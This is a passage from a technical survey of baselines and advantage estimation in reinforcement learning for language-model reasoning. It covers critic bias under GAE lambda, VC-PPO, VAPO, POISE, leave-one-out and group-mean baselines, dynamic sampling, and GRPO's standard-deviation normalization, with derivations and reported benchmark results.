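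All three columns still give the same average update. At $\lambda=1$ the restatement's credit is 0.625 in the three-eighths of responses that succeed and −0.375 in the rest, which averages to zero. At $\lambda=0$ its credit is always zero. An exact critic therefore removes noise from the credit without changing which choices are reinforced on average.

### What a wrong critic costs

No critic is exact, and the cost of its errors depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$ the prediction $V_\phi(h_t)$ uses only the text before the token, so it is a valid baseline however wrong it is, and its errors cost only variance. At $\lambda=0$ the advantage also contains $V_\phi(h_{t+1})$, which depends on the token itself. If $e(h)$ is the critic's error at $h$ and $s_t$ is the token's score function, the average update is off by

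$$\mathbb{E}\big[e(h_{t+1})\,s_t\big].$$

This is zero when the error is the same whichever token the policy picks, but not when the critic overrates some tokens and underrates others. Schulman and colleagues warned in 2015 that bias is worse than variance, because it can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited samples.

A critic is trained by regression, so it learns to use whatever predicts its target. Suppose that at some point on one problem, a model writes "let me double-check" half the time, and its chance of a correct answer is 0.5 whether or not it does. The model uses the phrase more often on easier problems, so the phrase correlates with success across the training data. The critic predicts 0.5 before the choice, 0.6 after the phrase and 0.4 without it. The score, which is the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the logit for this choice, is $+\tfrac12$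 with the phrase and $-\tfrac12$ without it.

At $\lambda=0$, a response with the phrase contributes $(0.6-0.5)\times\tfrac12=+0.05$, and a response without it contributes $(0.4-0.5)\times(-\tfrac12)=+0.05$. Every sample therefore makes the phrase more common, with zero variance, although the true gradient is zero. At $\lambda=1$, the contributions are $+0.25$ and $-0.25$ equally often, so they average to zero with variance 0.0625. If the critic had wrongly predicted 0.8 before the choice, the average would still be zero, but the variance would rise to 0.085.

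With few samples, the biased estimate is closer to the truth. Its squared error is always 0.0025, while the unbiased estimate's is $0.0625/n$ for $n$ responses, so the two are equal at $n=25$. Over a long run, though, the noise averages out, but the bias doesn't because it is always in the same direction.

The usual setting of $\lambda=0.95$ protects less against critic error than it seems to. If the error lasts until the end of the response, 100 tokens later, the average push is $0.05\times(1-0.95^{100})$, or 99.4% of the push at $\lambda=0$. If the error disappears after ten tokens, the push is still 40% of its size at $\lambda=0$.

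This error comes from the critic generalizing across texts. An exact critic would not have it, because each token the policy generates depends only on the text so far and a random draw. Once a prediction takes all of that text into account, a phrase can raise the expected reward only by changing what comes after it.

Suau (2025) argues in *Breaking Habits* that advantages can also weaken misleading correlations between observations and reward, because measuring an action against the value of its situation gives less weight to actions the policy already favours. This benefit comes from subtracting the value predicted before the action, while the bias in the example comes from the prediction made after it, so both effects can occur in the same run.

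### Repairing PPO for long reasoning

Critics became less popular after R1, which was trained without one. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) applied standard PPO to long mathematical reasoning. Responses became much shorter soon after training began, and accuracy fell.

The team had initialized the critic from a reward model, as is common. Because the reward model was trained to score finished responses, it gave low scores to unfinished text, and lower ones the earlier the text broke off. Predictions therefore rose as a response went on, which inflated the advantages of early tokens. Yuan and colleagues blame this inflation for the collapse, but an error that depends only on position adds the same amount to every token the policy might have chosen there, and so averages out. The bias formula suggests instead that the collapse happened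 because the critic made stopping look better than it was. The advantage of continuing includes a prediction that is too low, whereas the advantage of stopping uses the real reward in its place.

VC-PPO makes two changes to PPO. Before the main run, it freezes the policy and trains the critic on the final rewards of the policy's responses. During the run, it uses $\lambda=1$ for the critic's targets and a smaller $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages. With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with VC-PPO reached 41.9% on AIME, compared with 5.6% for plain PPO and 35.8% for GRPO. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%.

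Yuan and colleagues state that using an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient, but this is true only at $\lambda=1$. Their derivation correctly drops the subtracted prediction, yet at lower $\lambda$ the estimated return still includes the value function's predictions for later states. In their tests, accuracy was nevertheless higher at the biased settings, with 41.3% when the policy's $\lambda$ was 0.95 and 41.9% when it was 0.99, compared with 29.4% at the unbiased setting of 1.

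*VAPO* (2025), from the same company, raised the AIME 2024 score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 60, compared with a published 50 for DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Without critic pretraining the score was 11, and without the separate $\lambda$ for the critic it was 33. These figures show that training the critic badly greatly lowers the score. They are weaker evidence that a critic beats a group baseline, because VAPO also changed the clipping range and added a loss for imitating correct responses. VAPO still sampled each prompt 16 times.

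VAPO also sets the policy's $\lambda$ by response length $l$, as $\lambda=1-1/(\alpha l)$ with $\alpha=0.05$, because with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.95 the final reward has almost no effect on a token 100 places earlier. For an 8,000-token response, the formula gives 0.9975, so each token gets credit mainly for changes in the critic's prediction over the next 400 tokens or so. The actual reward still has a weight of only about two billionths at the first token, so the training signal for early tokens comes almost entirely from the critic.

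### Critics that miss the turning points

Later work found that even a pretrained critic can judge individual steps poorly. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) adopted VC-PPO's techniques, found them insufficient, and had the critic write out its reasoning before giving a value.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, tested a critic's predictions by stopping responses at intermediate points, sampling 128 to 256 continuations from each, and using the success rate as the reference value. The reference value often jumped between neighbouring points, while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat and sometimes moved the wrong way, a pattern the researchers call value flattening.

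They trace it partly to the training target. Within one response every token has the same target $R$, and the squared error splits into two parts,

$$\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-\bar v)^2,$$

where $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average prediction. The second part penalizes any variation within the response. With many responses through each prefix this would do no harm, since the minimum would still be the true value. The penalty matters because long prefixes rarely repeat. Neighbouring tokens also produce nearly identical gradients, which pull their predictions together.

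Li and colleagues' remedy, SP³O, trains the critic at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through a response, and adds a fourth near the end of long responses. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 45.6% with SP³O, compared with 37.6% for ordinary PPO and 39.3% for GRPO. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the lead over PPO shrank to two percentage points. Training at three randomly placed points gave 36.6%, so using fewer targets did not help by itself.

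The analysis sets $\lambda=1$, where a critic that predicts nearly the same value at every token adds no bias and acts much like a single baseline for the whole response. The gain on the smaller model therefore suggests that a baseline that changes from token to token helps even when it only reduces variance.

### Reading values from the model's own states

A critic as large as the policy roughly doubles memory use and the computation needed for optimization, according to *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (May 2026). The paper's method, POISE, replaces the critic with a linear regression on signals the policy already computes. The regression predicts the expected reward for a prompt from the policy's internal activations at the end of the prompt and at the end of its reasoning, along with measures of its uncertainty about its tokens.

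The activations at the end of a response depend on that response, so using them for its own baseline would break the condition for unbiasedness. POISE therefore samples two independent responses to each prompt and computes each one's baseline from the other's activations:

$$A^{(1)}=R^{(1)}-g(\phi^{(2)}),\qquad A^{(2)}=R^{(2)}-g(\phi^{(1)}),$$

where $\phi^{(i)}$ holds the signals from response $i$ and $g$ is the regression. Since the two responses are independent, these baselines add no bias. The regression also trains on the other response's reward, and the algorithm computes the current baselines before it updates $g$ on the new batch.

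On seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 50.1% when trained with POISE and 40.7% without this precaution, when each response supplied its own baseline. PPO with a full-sized critic reached 49.3%, so the regression did at least as well with much less compute.

Two responses per prompt also leave room for more prompts. For $B$ responses in total and $m$ per prompt, with the baseline held fixed, the covariance of the averaged gradient is

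$$\frac1B\,\Sigma_w+\frac mB\,\Sigma_b,$$

where $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance within prompts and $\Sigma_b$ the covariance between them. Spreading the same responses over more prompts shrinks the between-prompt part, which baselines leave in place. In training on six kinds of task, POISE averaged 58.1% over 17 benchmarks, compared with 56.8% for DAPO with eight responses per prompt. Using the other response's actual reward as the baseline gave 56.4%. On a second model, OLMo-3-7B, the averages were 49.9%, 48.0% and 48.3%.

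POISE gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it can estimate the baseline with little compute, but the baseline doesn't change as the response progresses. POISE leaves token-level values to future work.

### When a critic pays for itself

Most of these comparisons used one batch size, which can decide the winner. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, varied it across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They describe each method by two numbers. The alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the method's average update and the true gradient, and the noise scale $\nu$ is its variance relative to the squared length of that average. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine between the update and the true gradient is roughly

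$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

A critic usually lowers $\nu$, which helps when $B$ is small. But bootstrapping from an imperfect critic also lowers $c$, which no batch size can correct. The double-check example had the same trade-off, with a break-even point of 25 responses.

The training results are consistent with this account. On single-answer mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best PPO variant led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batches of 4 and 16 responses, but GRPO matched or beat every PPO variant at 1,024 and above. The second language-model task was longer, with agents typing commands into a computer terminal for up to 64 turns. PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batches of 128 and 512 on this task, and GRPO caught up only at 2,048. In simulated robot tasks, GRPO also needed larger batches to catch up when the tasks were longer.

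Critics that bootstrapped heavily were the first to fall behind GRPO as batches grew. On mathematics, GRPO overtook them once batches reached 1,024 responses, but it only matched critics that bootstrapped less. VAPO bootstraps more heavily than any setting in this study, so its success with a larger model may not carry over to short tasks with big batches.

In the terminal experiments, PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the computing time (91 GPU-hours instead of 342). At 2,048 responses per update, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computing time. However, each terminal configuration was trained only once, and the critics received the hidden grading tests as input. A baseline can legitimately use such information if it doesn't depend on the token the policy is about to choose, but a critic without it might do worse.

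A critic is therefore most useful when responses are long and take so much compute that a run can generate only a few per prompt. In the terminal runs, generating responses took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time, and running the sandboxed computers added to the cost. *SAPO* (2026) is designed for such agents. It uses one model as both policy and critic, and needs only one response per prompt. *FOCUS* (2026) keeps a separate critic and samples extra continuations only where they should improve its predictions most. When responses are short and sampling takes little compute, Wei and colleagues' results favour large batches without a critic. If a critic is used with larger batches, their results favour a $\lambda$ close to 1. In their robot tasks, $\lambda=1$ scored within 0.004 of the lightest bootstrapping on a scale from 0 to 1, so removing the bias had almost no effect on performance.

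## Using other responses to the same prompt as the baseline

Averaging the rewards of several responses to the same prompt is a more direct way to estimate the expected reward than training a critic. The same responses are used for both the baseline and the update, so there is no critic network to train or store.

### Two ways to average the group

For the leave-one-out baseline, the model writes $G$ responses to a prompt and the grader scores them all. The algorithm then compares each response with the average of the other $G-1$:

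$$A_i^{\text{loo}}=R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j.$$

Kool and colleagues proposed the method in 2019, and Ahmadian and colleagues applied it to language models in 2024 under the name RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out).

The sampler draws the responses independently, so the other rewards don't depend on response $i$. The baseline therefore meets the condition for unbiasedness, and the average update is exactly $\nabla_\theta J$. Unlike a critic's prediction, the baseline is also an unbiased estimate of the value function at the start of the response under the current policy. But it is noisy when $G$ is small, and it stays the same for the whole response.

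GRPO subtracts the mean $\bar R$ of all $G$ rewards, including the response's own. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, a step that the variant Dr. GRPO leaves out and that the next section takes up. Without the division, the two baselines are almost the same thing. The other rewards add up to $G\bar R-R_i$, so

$$A_i^{\text{loo}}=R_i-\frac{G\bar R-R_i}{G-1}=\frac{G}{G-1}\,(R_i-\bar R),\qquad\text{or}\qquad R_i-\bar R=\frac{G-1}{G}\,A_i^{\text{loo}}.$$

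In the batch of eight responses with three correct, the group mean is 0.375, so the advantage is +0.625 for a correct response and −0.375 for a wrong one. Leaving each response out of its own baseline changes the baseline to 2/7 for a correct response and 3/7 for a wrong one. The advantages become +0.714 and −0.429, both larger in magnitude by a factor of 8/7.

The group mean contains $R_i/G$, so subtracting it removes an eighth of each response's own reward when $G = 8$. The rest of the mean comes from other responses, and its effect on the update averages out. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) therefore gives the expected update as $\frac{G-1}{G}\nabla_\theta J$. The factor shrinks the update without changing its direction, so a slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference. For this reason, *Le Critique* calls the group mean technically biased but not too problematic.

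The equivalence requires groups of equal size. If timeouts left one prompt with two graded responses and another with 64, the group mean would halve the first prompt's gradient and reduce the second's by only 1.6%, whereas the leave-one-out baseline would shrink neither.

### What a larger group buys

An average of $G-1$ rewards is itself noisy. If one reward has variance $\sigma^2$, the leave-one-out baseline has variance $\sigma^2/(G-1)$, and because it is independent of $R_i$, the two variances add:

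$$\operatorname{Var}(A_i^{\text{loo}})=\sigma^2\Big(1+\frac{1}{G-1}\Big).$$

Using the mean reward of the other responses as the baseline, instead of the exact expected reward, doubles the variance with two responses in the group and raises it by 14% with eight and 1.6% with 64. Subtracting the full group mean gives a smaller variance, but only because it also shrinks the signal.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found a revealing way to write the leave-one-out gradient, as an average over all pairs of responses in the group:

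$$\hat g=\binom G2^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac12\,(R_i-R_j)(s_i-s_j).$$

A pair with equal rewards contributes nothing. A mixed pair, with one correct and one wrong response, moves the policy toward the correct one, and the scores of any opening text they share cancel. In the batch of eight, 15 of the 28 pairs are mixed. Statisticians call an average of this form a U-statistic, and theory dating from 1948 gives the size of its error.

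Zhou and colleagues compared the group baseline with one that used the true expected reward, for a small Qwen model on 500 arithmetic questions. The two were already close with eight responses per question and nearly indistinguishable with 32 or 64. They also proved that for large groups no baseline based on the prompt alone does better, but the proof assumes that the gap between the value function and the optimal baseline can be ignored.

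The earlier formula for dividing a fixed number of responses among prompts held the baseline fixed. In November 2026, Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, gave the exact trade-off for a baseline estimated within the group. For $B$ prompts with $G$ responses each, the expected squared error of the gradient is

$$\frac{c_1}{B}+\frac{c_2}{BG}+\frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}.$$

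Here $c_1$ measures how much the true gradients of different prompts differ, $c_2$ is the noise from sampling responses when the baseline is exact, and $c_3$ is the extra noise from estimating the baseline within the group. If the total number of responses $BG$ is fixed, a larger group increases the first term, leaves the second alone and reduces the third. The error is smallest at

$$G^*=1+\sqrt{c_3/c_1}.$$

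Gong and colleagues estimated the ratios after 150 training steps, using only the weights in the last four blocks of each network. On all five sets of problems, $c_3/c_2$ was between 0.91 and 1.01, so estimating the baseline multiplies the sampling noise by roughly $1+1/(G-1)$, as the simple calculation suggests. The ratio $c_3/c_1$ varied far more. The last three columns below come from putting the measured ratios into the formula.

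| Training problems | $c_3/c_1$ | Best $G$ | Extra error at $G=8$ | Extra error at $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | 7 | 4 | 20% | 420% |
| Decimal arithmetic | 28 | 6 | 1% | 134% |
| Prime factorization | 41 | 7 | under 1% | 87% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 291 | 18 | 4% | 10% |
| DAPO's competition problems | 507 | 24 | 6% | 4% |

On the two realistic sets, any group size from 8 to 64 gives an error within about 10% of the best achievable, but on the narrow synthetic tasks, large groups waste most of the budget.

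Since the best group size varies between tasks and during training, Gong and colleagues estimate it from a pilot sample and update it about every 50 steps. This is difficult because $c_1$ is tiny. On DAPO's problems, with eight pilot responses per prompt, the plain estimate of $c_1$ would average nearly 80 times the true value, because it counts sampling noise as differences between prompts. Subtracting that bias can leave an estimate at or below zero, in which case the rule chooses the largest group allowed. They therefore add a penalty for the estimate's uncertainty, which discourages large groups when the pilot is too small to justify them. In 27 of 30 combinations of pilot sizes, the penalized rule gave a lower average gradient error than either unpenalized estimate.

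The effect on the trained models is harder to judge. Qwen3-8B averaged 45.1% on ten mathematics benchmarks with the adaptive rule, and 44.2%, 41.4% and 44.5% with fixed groups of 16, 32 and 64. The adaptive rule added 7% to 10% to training time across the experiments. The error formula has a single minimum, so it can't explain the dip at 32. Variation between runs is the likely cause, and the dip is several times larger than the adaptive rule's lead. Zhou and colleagues also compared group sizes, using GSM8K with 1,024 responses per update. Groups of 32 did best at all but one checkpoint, but most differences between sizes were not statistically significant over five runs.

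### Groups in which every response gets the same reward

If all eight responses are wrong, or all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the update. For a prompt with success rate $p$, this happens with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

With a success rate of 3/8 and $G=8$, all responses get the same reward in only 2% of groups. With a success rate of 5%, this happens in 66% of groups, and doubling the group size to 16 lowers this only to 44%.

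*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had tried 64 times each. The expected share of uniform-reward groups was 59% at $G=4$, 44% at $G=8$, 32% at $G=16$ and 17% at $G=64$. For 11.2% of the problems, all 64 attempts had the same result. A larger group could still help with some of these, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail 64 times in a row more often than not. The paper's conclusion that no group size would help with them is therefore too strong.

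Uniform-reward groups waste computation, but they don't bias the leave-one-out update, because its average over all groups, including their zeros, equals $\nabla_\theta J$. At a 5% success rate, only about a third of groups of eight have mixed rewards, so the average update in those groups is about three times the true gradient.

DAPO avoids the waste with dynamic sampling. It generates more groups than it needs, discards those with uniform rewards, and continues until the batch holds only mixed groups. Bay and Yearick simulated this with 6,000 prompts, each reduced to a single adjustable success probability. Dynamic sampling raised success on the hardest prompts fastest, but it needed 3.5 times as many samples. The number of extra samples tends to grow during training, because prompts the model has mastered produce all-correct groups.

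Whether dynamic sampling changes the average direction depends on what replaces a discarded group. Let $m$ be the probability that a prompt's group is mixed. If the algorithm moves on to another random prompt, each prompt's group is kept with probability $m$, and the average update from a kept group is the prompt's true gradient divided by $m$. The two factors cancel, so the average batch update still points along $\nabla_\theta J$ but is larger. If the algorithm instead retries the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, as Bay and Yearick's simulation appears to do, the division by $m$ remains. A prompt with a 5% success rate then counts about three times as much as one with mostly mixed groups.

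### Are group-relative advantages biased?

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) argues that using the group mean as the baseline systematically biases advantage estimates. The paper considers only mixed groups, which contain both correct and wrong responses, because no others produce an update. At a 5% success rate with $G=8$, the average reward is 0.05 across all groups but $0.05/0.337\approx0.15$ across the third that are mixed. With 0.15 as the baseline, a correct response gets an advantage of about 0.85 instead of the 0.95 it would get with the true expected reward, and a wrong one gets −0.15 instead of −0.05. By the same reasoning, the baseline is too low on easy prompts. The paper concludes that the model learns too little from hard prompts and exploits easy ones too much.

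The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. In the all-wrong groups the baseline is too low, at 0 instead of 0.05, and the errors cancel over all groups. Yang and colleagues remark that leaving out the uniform-reward groups does not change the path of training. This is true when those groups contribute zero, but training then still follows the unconditional estimator, which averages $\frac{G-1}{G}$ of the true gradient on every prompt, hard or easy. Within mixed groups, the average update for a hard prompt is too large, not too small.

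A short calculation shows why the direction survives even when the baseline is wrong. With 0/1 rewards, the expected reward is the success rate $p$, and $\nabla_\theta p=\mathbb{E}[R\,s]$. Since the score function averages to zero overall, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[s\mid R=1]=\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[s\mid R=0]=-\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{1-p}.$$

Both averages lie along $\nabla_\theta p$. So any rule that computes advantages from the group's rewards alone, and makes them positive for correct responses and negative for wrong ones, gives an average update in the right direction for that prompt. Counting only mixed groups changes only the length of that average update. Such a rule can, however, distort how much one prompt counts relative to another.

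Yang and colleagues' correction, HA-DW (history-aware adaptive difficulty weighting), is a rule of this kind. It keeps a running average $C$ of the model's accuracy over past batches and compares each group's mean reward $\bar R$ with it. On a prompt that is harder than average, it multiplies the advantages of correct responses by $e^{|\bar R-C|}$ and those of wrong responses by $e^{-|\bar R-C|}$. On an easier prompt, it swaps the two factors. It then rescales all the advantages by a constant. With $C=0.5$ and one correct response in eight, the factors before rescaling are 1.46 for the correct response and 0.69 for the wrong ones.

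Yang and colleagues added HA-DW to GRPO and two of its variants, and tested each on three models and five mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy rose in all nine combinations of algorithm and model, by 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points. With GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, it rose from 46.5% to 48.7%, and the gain on the MATH benchmark came mainly from the harder problems.

These gains seem to come from how HA-DW changes the weights of prompts and of successes relative to failures, and probably not from removing a bias. Doubling the group to 16 shrinks that bias by about 60% at a 5% success rate, yet it raised average accuracy only from 46.5% to 47.0%. The history also plays a limited part, because replacing $C$ with a fixed threshold of 0.4 reached 48.1%. With $C=0.5$, prompts with success rates of 5% and 95% both count about 1.4 times as much as before. At 95%, this happens because the rare wrong responses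 contribute most of the gradient and HA-DW amplifies them. This increase conflicts with the paper's description of the method as damping easy prompts.

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026) sorts advantage formulas by the total weight they give to successes and to failures, and places HA-DW among those that weight the two unequally. In the paper's programming experiments with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, extra weight on successes made outputs lose variety sooner. Extra weight on failures sped up early learning, but the gains later faded. The paper recommends favouring successes only on prompts with low success rates, as HA-DW does.

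### Borrowing from other prompts and earlier batches

A group baseline doesn't use what the run has learned from other prompts and previous updates. That information is useful when groups are small. Suppose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the model writes two responses per prompt. As an estimate of the prompt's success rate, the other response's reward has a mean squared error of 1/6, while the average over all prompts, 0.5, has an error of 1/12. The best mixture puts one third of the weight on the other response and two thirds on the overall average, and its error is 1/18. Compared with a baseline that uses the other responses alone, the best mixture lowers the variance of the centered reward by a third with two responses per prompt, but by only 3% with eight.

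*Shrinking the Variance* proposes this kind of mixed baseline, which adds no bias as long as the overall average excludes the response being scored. BASIS (2026) shares information across a batch in which each prompt has only one response.

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* pools results over time, keeping a running estimate of each prompt's success rate that gives less weight to older results as the policy changes. Because the estimate predates the current response, it adds no bias even when it is out of date. It also provides a training signal when every response in a group gets the same reward. If the running estimate is 0.05 and all eight new responses fail, each gets an advantage of −0.05 instead of the zero that a group-mean baseline would give.

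Whatever noise remains, the algorithm can respond by taking smaller steps. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* derives a learning rate of

$$\eta=\frac1L\cdot\frac{n\rho}{1+n\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts in the batch, $\rho$ is the squared length of the true gradient divided by the variance of a single-sample estimate, and $L$ bounds how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. When $n\rho=1$, the step is half the size that a noiseless gradient would allow. In tests on Qwen3-4B-Base, this rule improved results with leave-one-out baselines and with GRPO, and adding the paper's gradient-weighted baseline improved them further.

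## Dividing by the group's spread and by response length

Subtracting the group's mean reward doesn't change the average direction of the update. GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and each response's contribution by its number of tokens. Neither division is a baseline, and either can change the update's average direction.

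### The group-normalized advantage

The advantage of response $i$ in GRPO is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j-\bar R)^2}.$$

In the batch of eight with three correct responses, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. A correct response gets $0.625/0.484=+1.29$ and a wrong one gets $-0.375/0.484=-0.77$. If only one of the eight were correct, the standard deviation would be 0.331 and the advantages would be +2.65 and −0.38. That single correct response would count about twice as much as each of the three did, compared with 1.4 times as much without dividing by the standard deviation.

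With 0/1 rewards, everything depends on the fraction $\hat p$ of correct responses in the group. Squaring a 0 or a 1 changes nothing, so the mean of the squared rewards is also $\hat p$. Subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance,

$$\sigma^2=\hat p-\hat p^2=\hat p\,(1-\hat p),$$

and dividing $1-\hat p$ and $-\hat p$ by its square root gives

$$A^+=\sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}},\qquad A^-=-\sqrt{\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}}.$$

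*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the same formulas and adds that the total advantage of the correct responses always equals that of the wrong ones in magnitude. A single success among 64 attempts gets an advantage of 7.9, and a single failure gets −7.9. When every response in a group gets the same reward, $\sigma$ is zero, so programs either skip the group or add a small constant to the denominator.

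### A reweighting of prompts

Dividing by $\sigma$ is not a control variate, because it subtracts nothing. Within one group $\sigma$ is a single number, so the division changes the length of that group's update but not its direction. However, a batch sums the updates of groups from many prompts, and each group has its own $\sigma$.

Bay and Yearick give a compact form for the effect. Let $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ be the average score functions of the correct and the wrong responses in a mixed group. Subtracting the mean alone gives the update $\sigma^2(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$, and GRPO gives $\sigma(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$. The average of $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$ is $\nabla_\theta p/[p(1-p)]$, by the formulas in the previous section, and in a large group $\sigma^2$ is close to $p(1-p)$. The update without the division therefore averages $\nabla_\theta p$, while GRPO's averages

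$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big).$$

So with large groups, GRPO performs gradient ascent on $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ for each prompt instead of on the success rate $p$. Statisticians have long applied this function to observed proportions because it makes their variance nearly the same whatever the true proportion is. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives GRPO from this objective, and notes that the practical version gives a biased estimate of the objective's gradient because it uses noisy group statistics. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that for any group size, GRPO performs gradient ascent on some increasing function of each prompt's success rate.

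Both objectives are highest when the model solves every prompt, but an update can raise one and lower the other. For example, suppose an update raises one prompt's success rate from 5% to 10% and lowers another's from 50% to 42%. Their average success rate falls by 1.5 percentage points, but the sum of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ rises by 0.03, because a five-point gain from 5% adds almost twice as much to the sum as a five-point gain from 50%.

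Group size affects how strongly GRPO favors prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves. Averaging Bay and Yearick's formula over the possible numbers of correct responses gives the weight on $\nabla_\theta p$, shown here relative to the weight for a prompt that the model solves half the time.

| Success rate | $G=8$ | $G=64$ | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
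| 10% or 90% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 5% or 95% | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 1% or 99% | 1.4 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

With eight responses per prompt, the ratio cannot exceed 1.43, because the hardest prompts mostly produce groups in which every response gets the same reward. The arcsine formula therefore overstates the ratio in a typical run. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) describes the same pattern geometrically. When prompts are measured by the angle $\arcsin\sqrt p$, they all get the same push except those within about $1/\sqrt G$ of either end.

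Bay and Yearick calculated how much of the total gradient on Big-Math would come from prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90%. In the large-group limit, dividing by the group's standard deviation raised the share from 13.9% to 24.7%, but in their simulation with groups of eight it rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. In the same simulation, the hardest quarter of prompts reached a mean success rate of 0.99 in 150 steps with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. If both runs used the same learning rate, part of that gap comes from GRPO's larger steps, because the standard deviation of 0/1 rewards is at most 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update.

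The same weight appears when training includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) solves for the best policy after one round of GRPO with such a penalty. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $p$ the success rate before the round, its solution implies that the odds of a correct response become

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right),$$

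leaving aside the small constant in the denominator. The multiplier is smallest at $p=0.5$ and grows toward both ends.

### Division as an adaptive step size

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the group's spread as a way of choosing step sizes. The safe length of a gradient step depends on curvature, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, a long step overshoots. When the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves a prompt, the success rate changes slowly with the weights and has little curvature, so a longer step is safe.

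They make this precise for a simplified model. The curvature for a prompt with success rate $p$ is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$ at the current weights, and at most a constant times $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ anywhere within one normalized step. A standard rule sets the step size to the inverse of the curvature bound, which here means dividing by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, as GRPO does. The resulting convergence guarantee is better than the one for undivided updates when the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. A single prompt has a standard deviation of 0.4 when its success rate is 20% or 80%.

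The proof needs strong assumptions. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, the policy is a softmax over fixed features, the algorithm knows every gradient exactly, and the gradients of different prompts are orthogonal. The first assumption fails for real mathematics problems, which have many correct write-ups. The orthogonality assumption matters most for the dispute, because it means that a step that helps one prompt never hurts another. The two-prompt conflict above therefore cannot arise, and reweighting affects only speed. The proof also compares upper bounds on error, and a method with a smaller upper bound is not necessarily faster in every case.

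Ge and colleagues then checked how closely real training resembles the model. A standard proxy for curvature had a correlation of 0.41 with reward variance at the same training step and essentially none across different steps. Gradients of different prompts were nearly orthogonal at the start of training on GSM8K but became increasingly coupled.

The training comparisons included a control that divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which rescales every prompt equally. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, all the methods' results overlapped for the first 100 steps. By step 300, per-prompt division led mean subtraction alone by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, and the lead later narrowed. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on harder MATH problems showed the same pattern on a held-out competition test. When the same model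 was trained on a set it had already largely solved, the methods finished within one standard deviation of each other over three seeds. A 2025 abstract of *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* reported that normalization consistently improves convergence. The later experiments support the narrower claim that it helps while a run still has many unsolved prompts of varied difficulty.

On the largely solved set, a variant called IS-GRPO did best. It samples prompts with probability proportional to their reward standard deviation, then divides by that standard deviation. The two factors cancel, so its average update points along the gradient of the plain success rate. It also stops sampling prompts that the model always solves. This result suggests that a run can normalize its steps and avoid wasting samples without changing what it optimizes, so it does not favor the arcsine objective.

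### Difficulty bias and lucky answers

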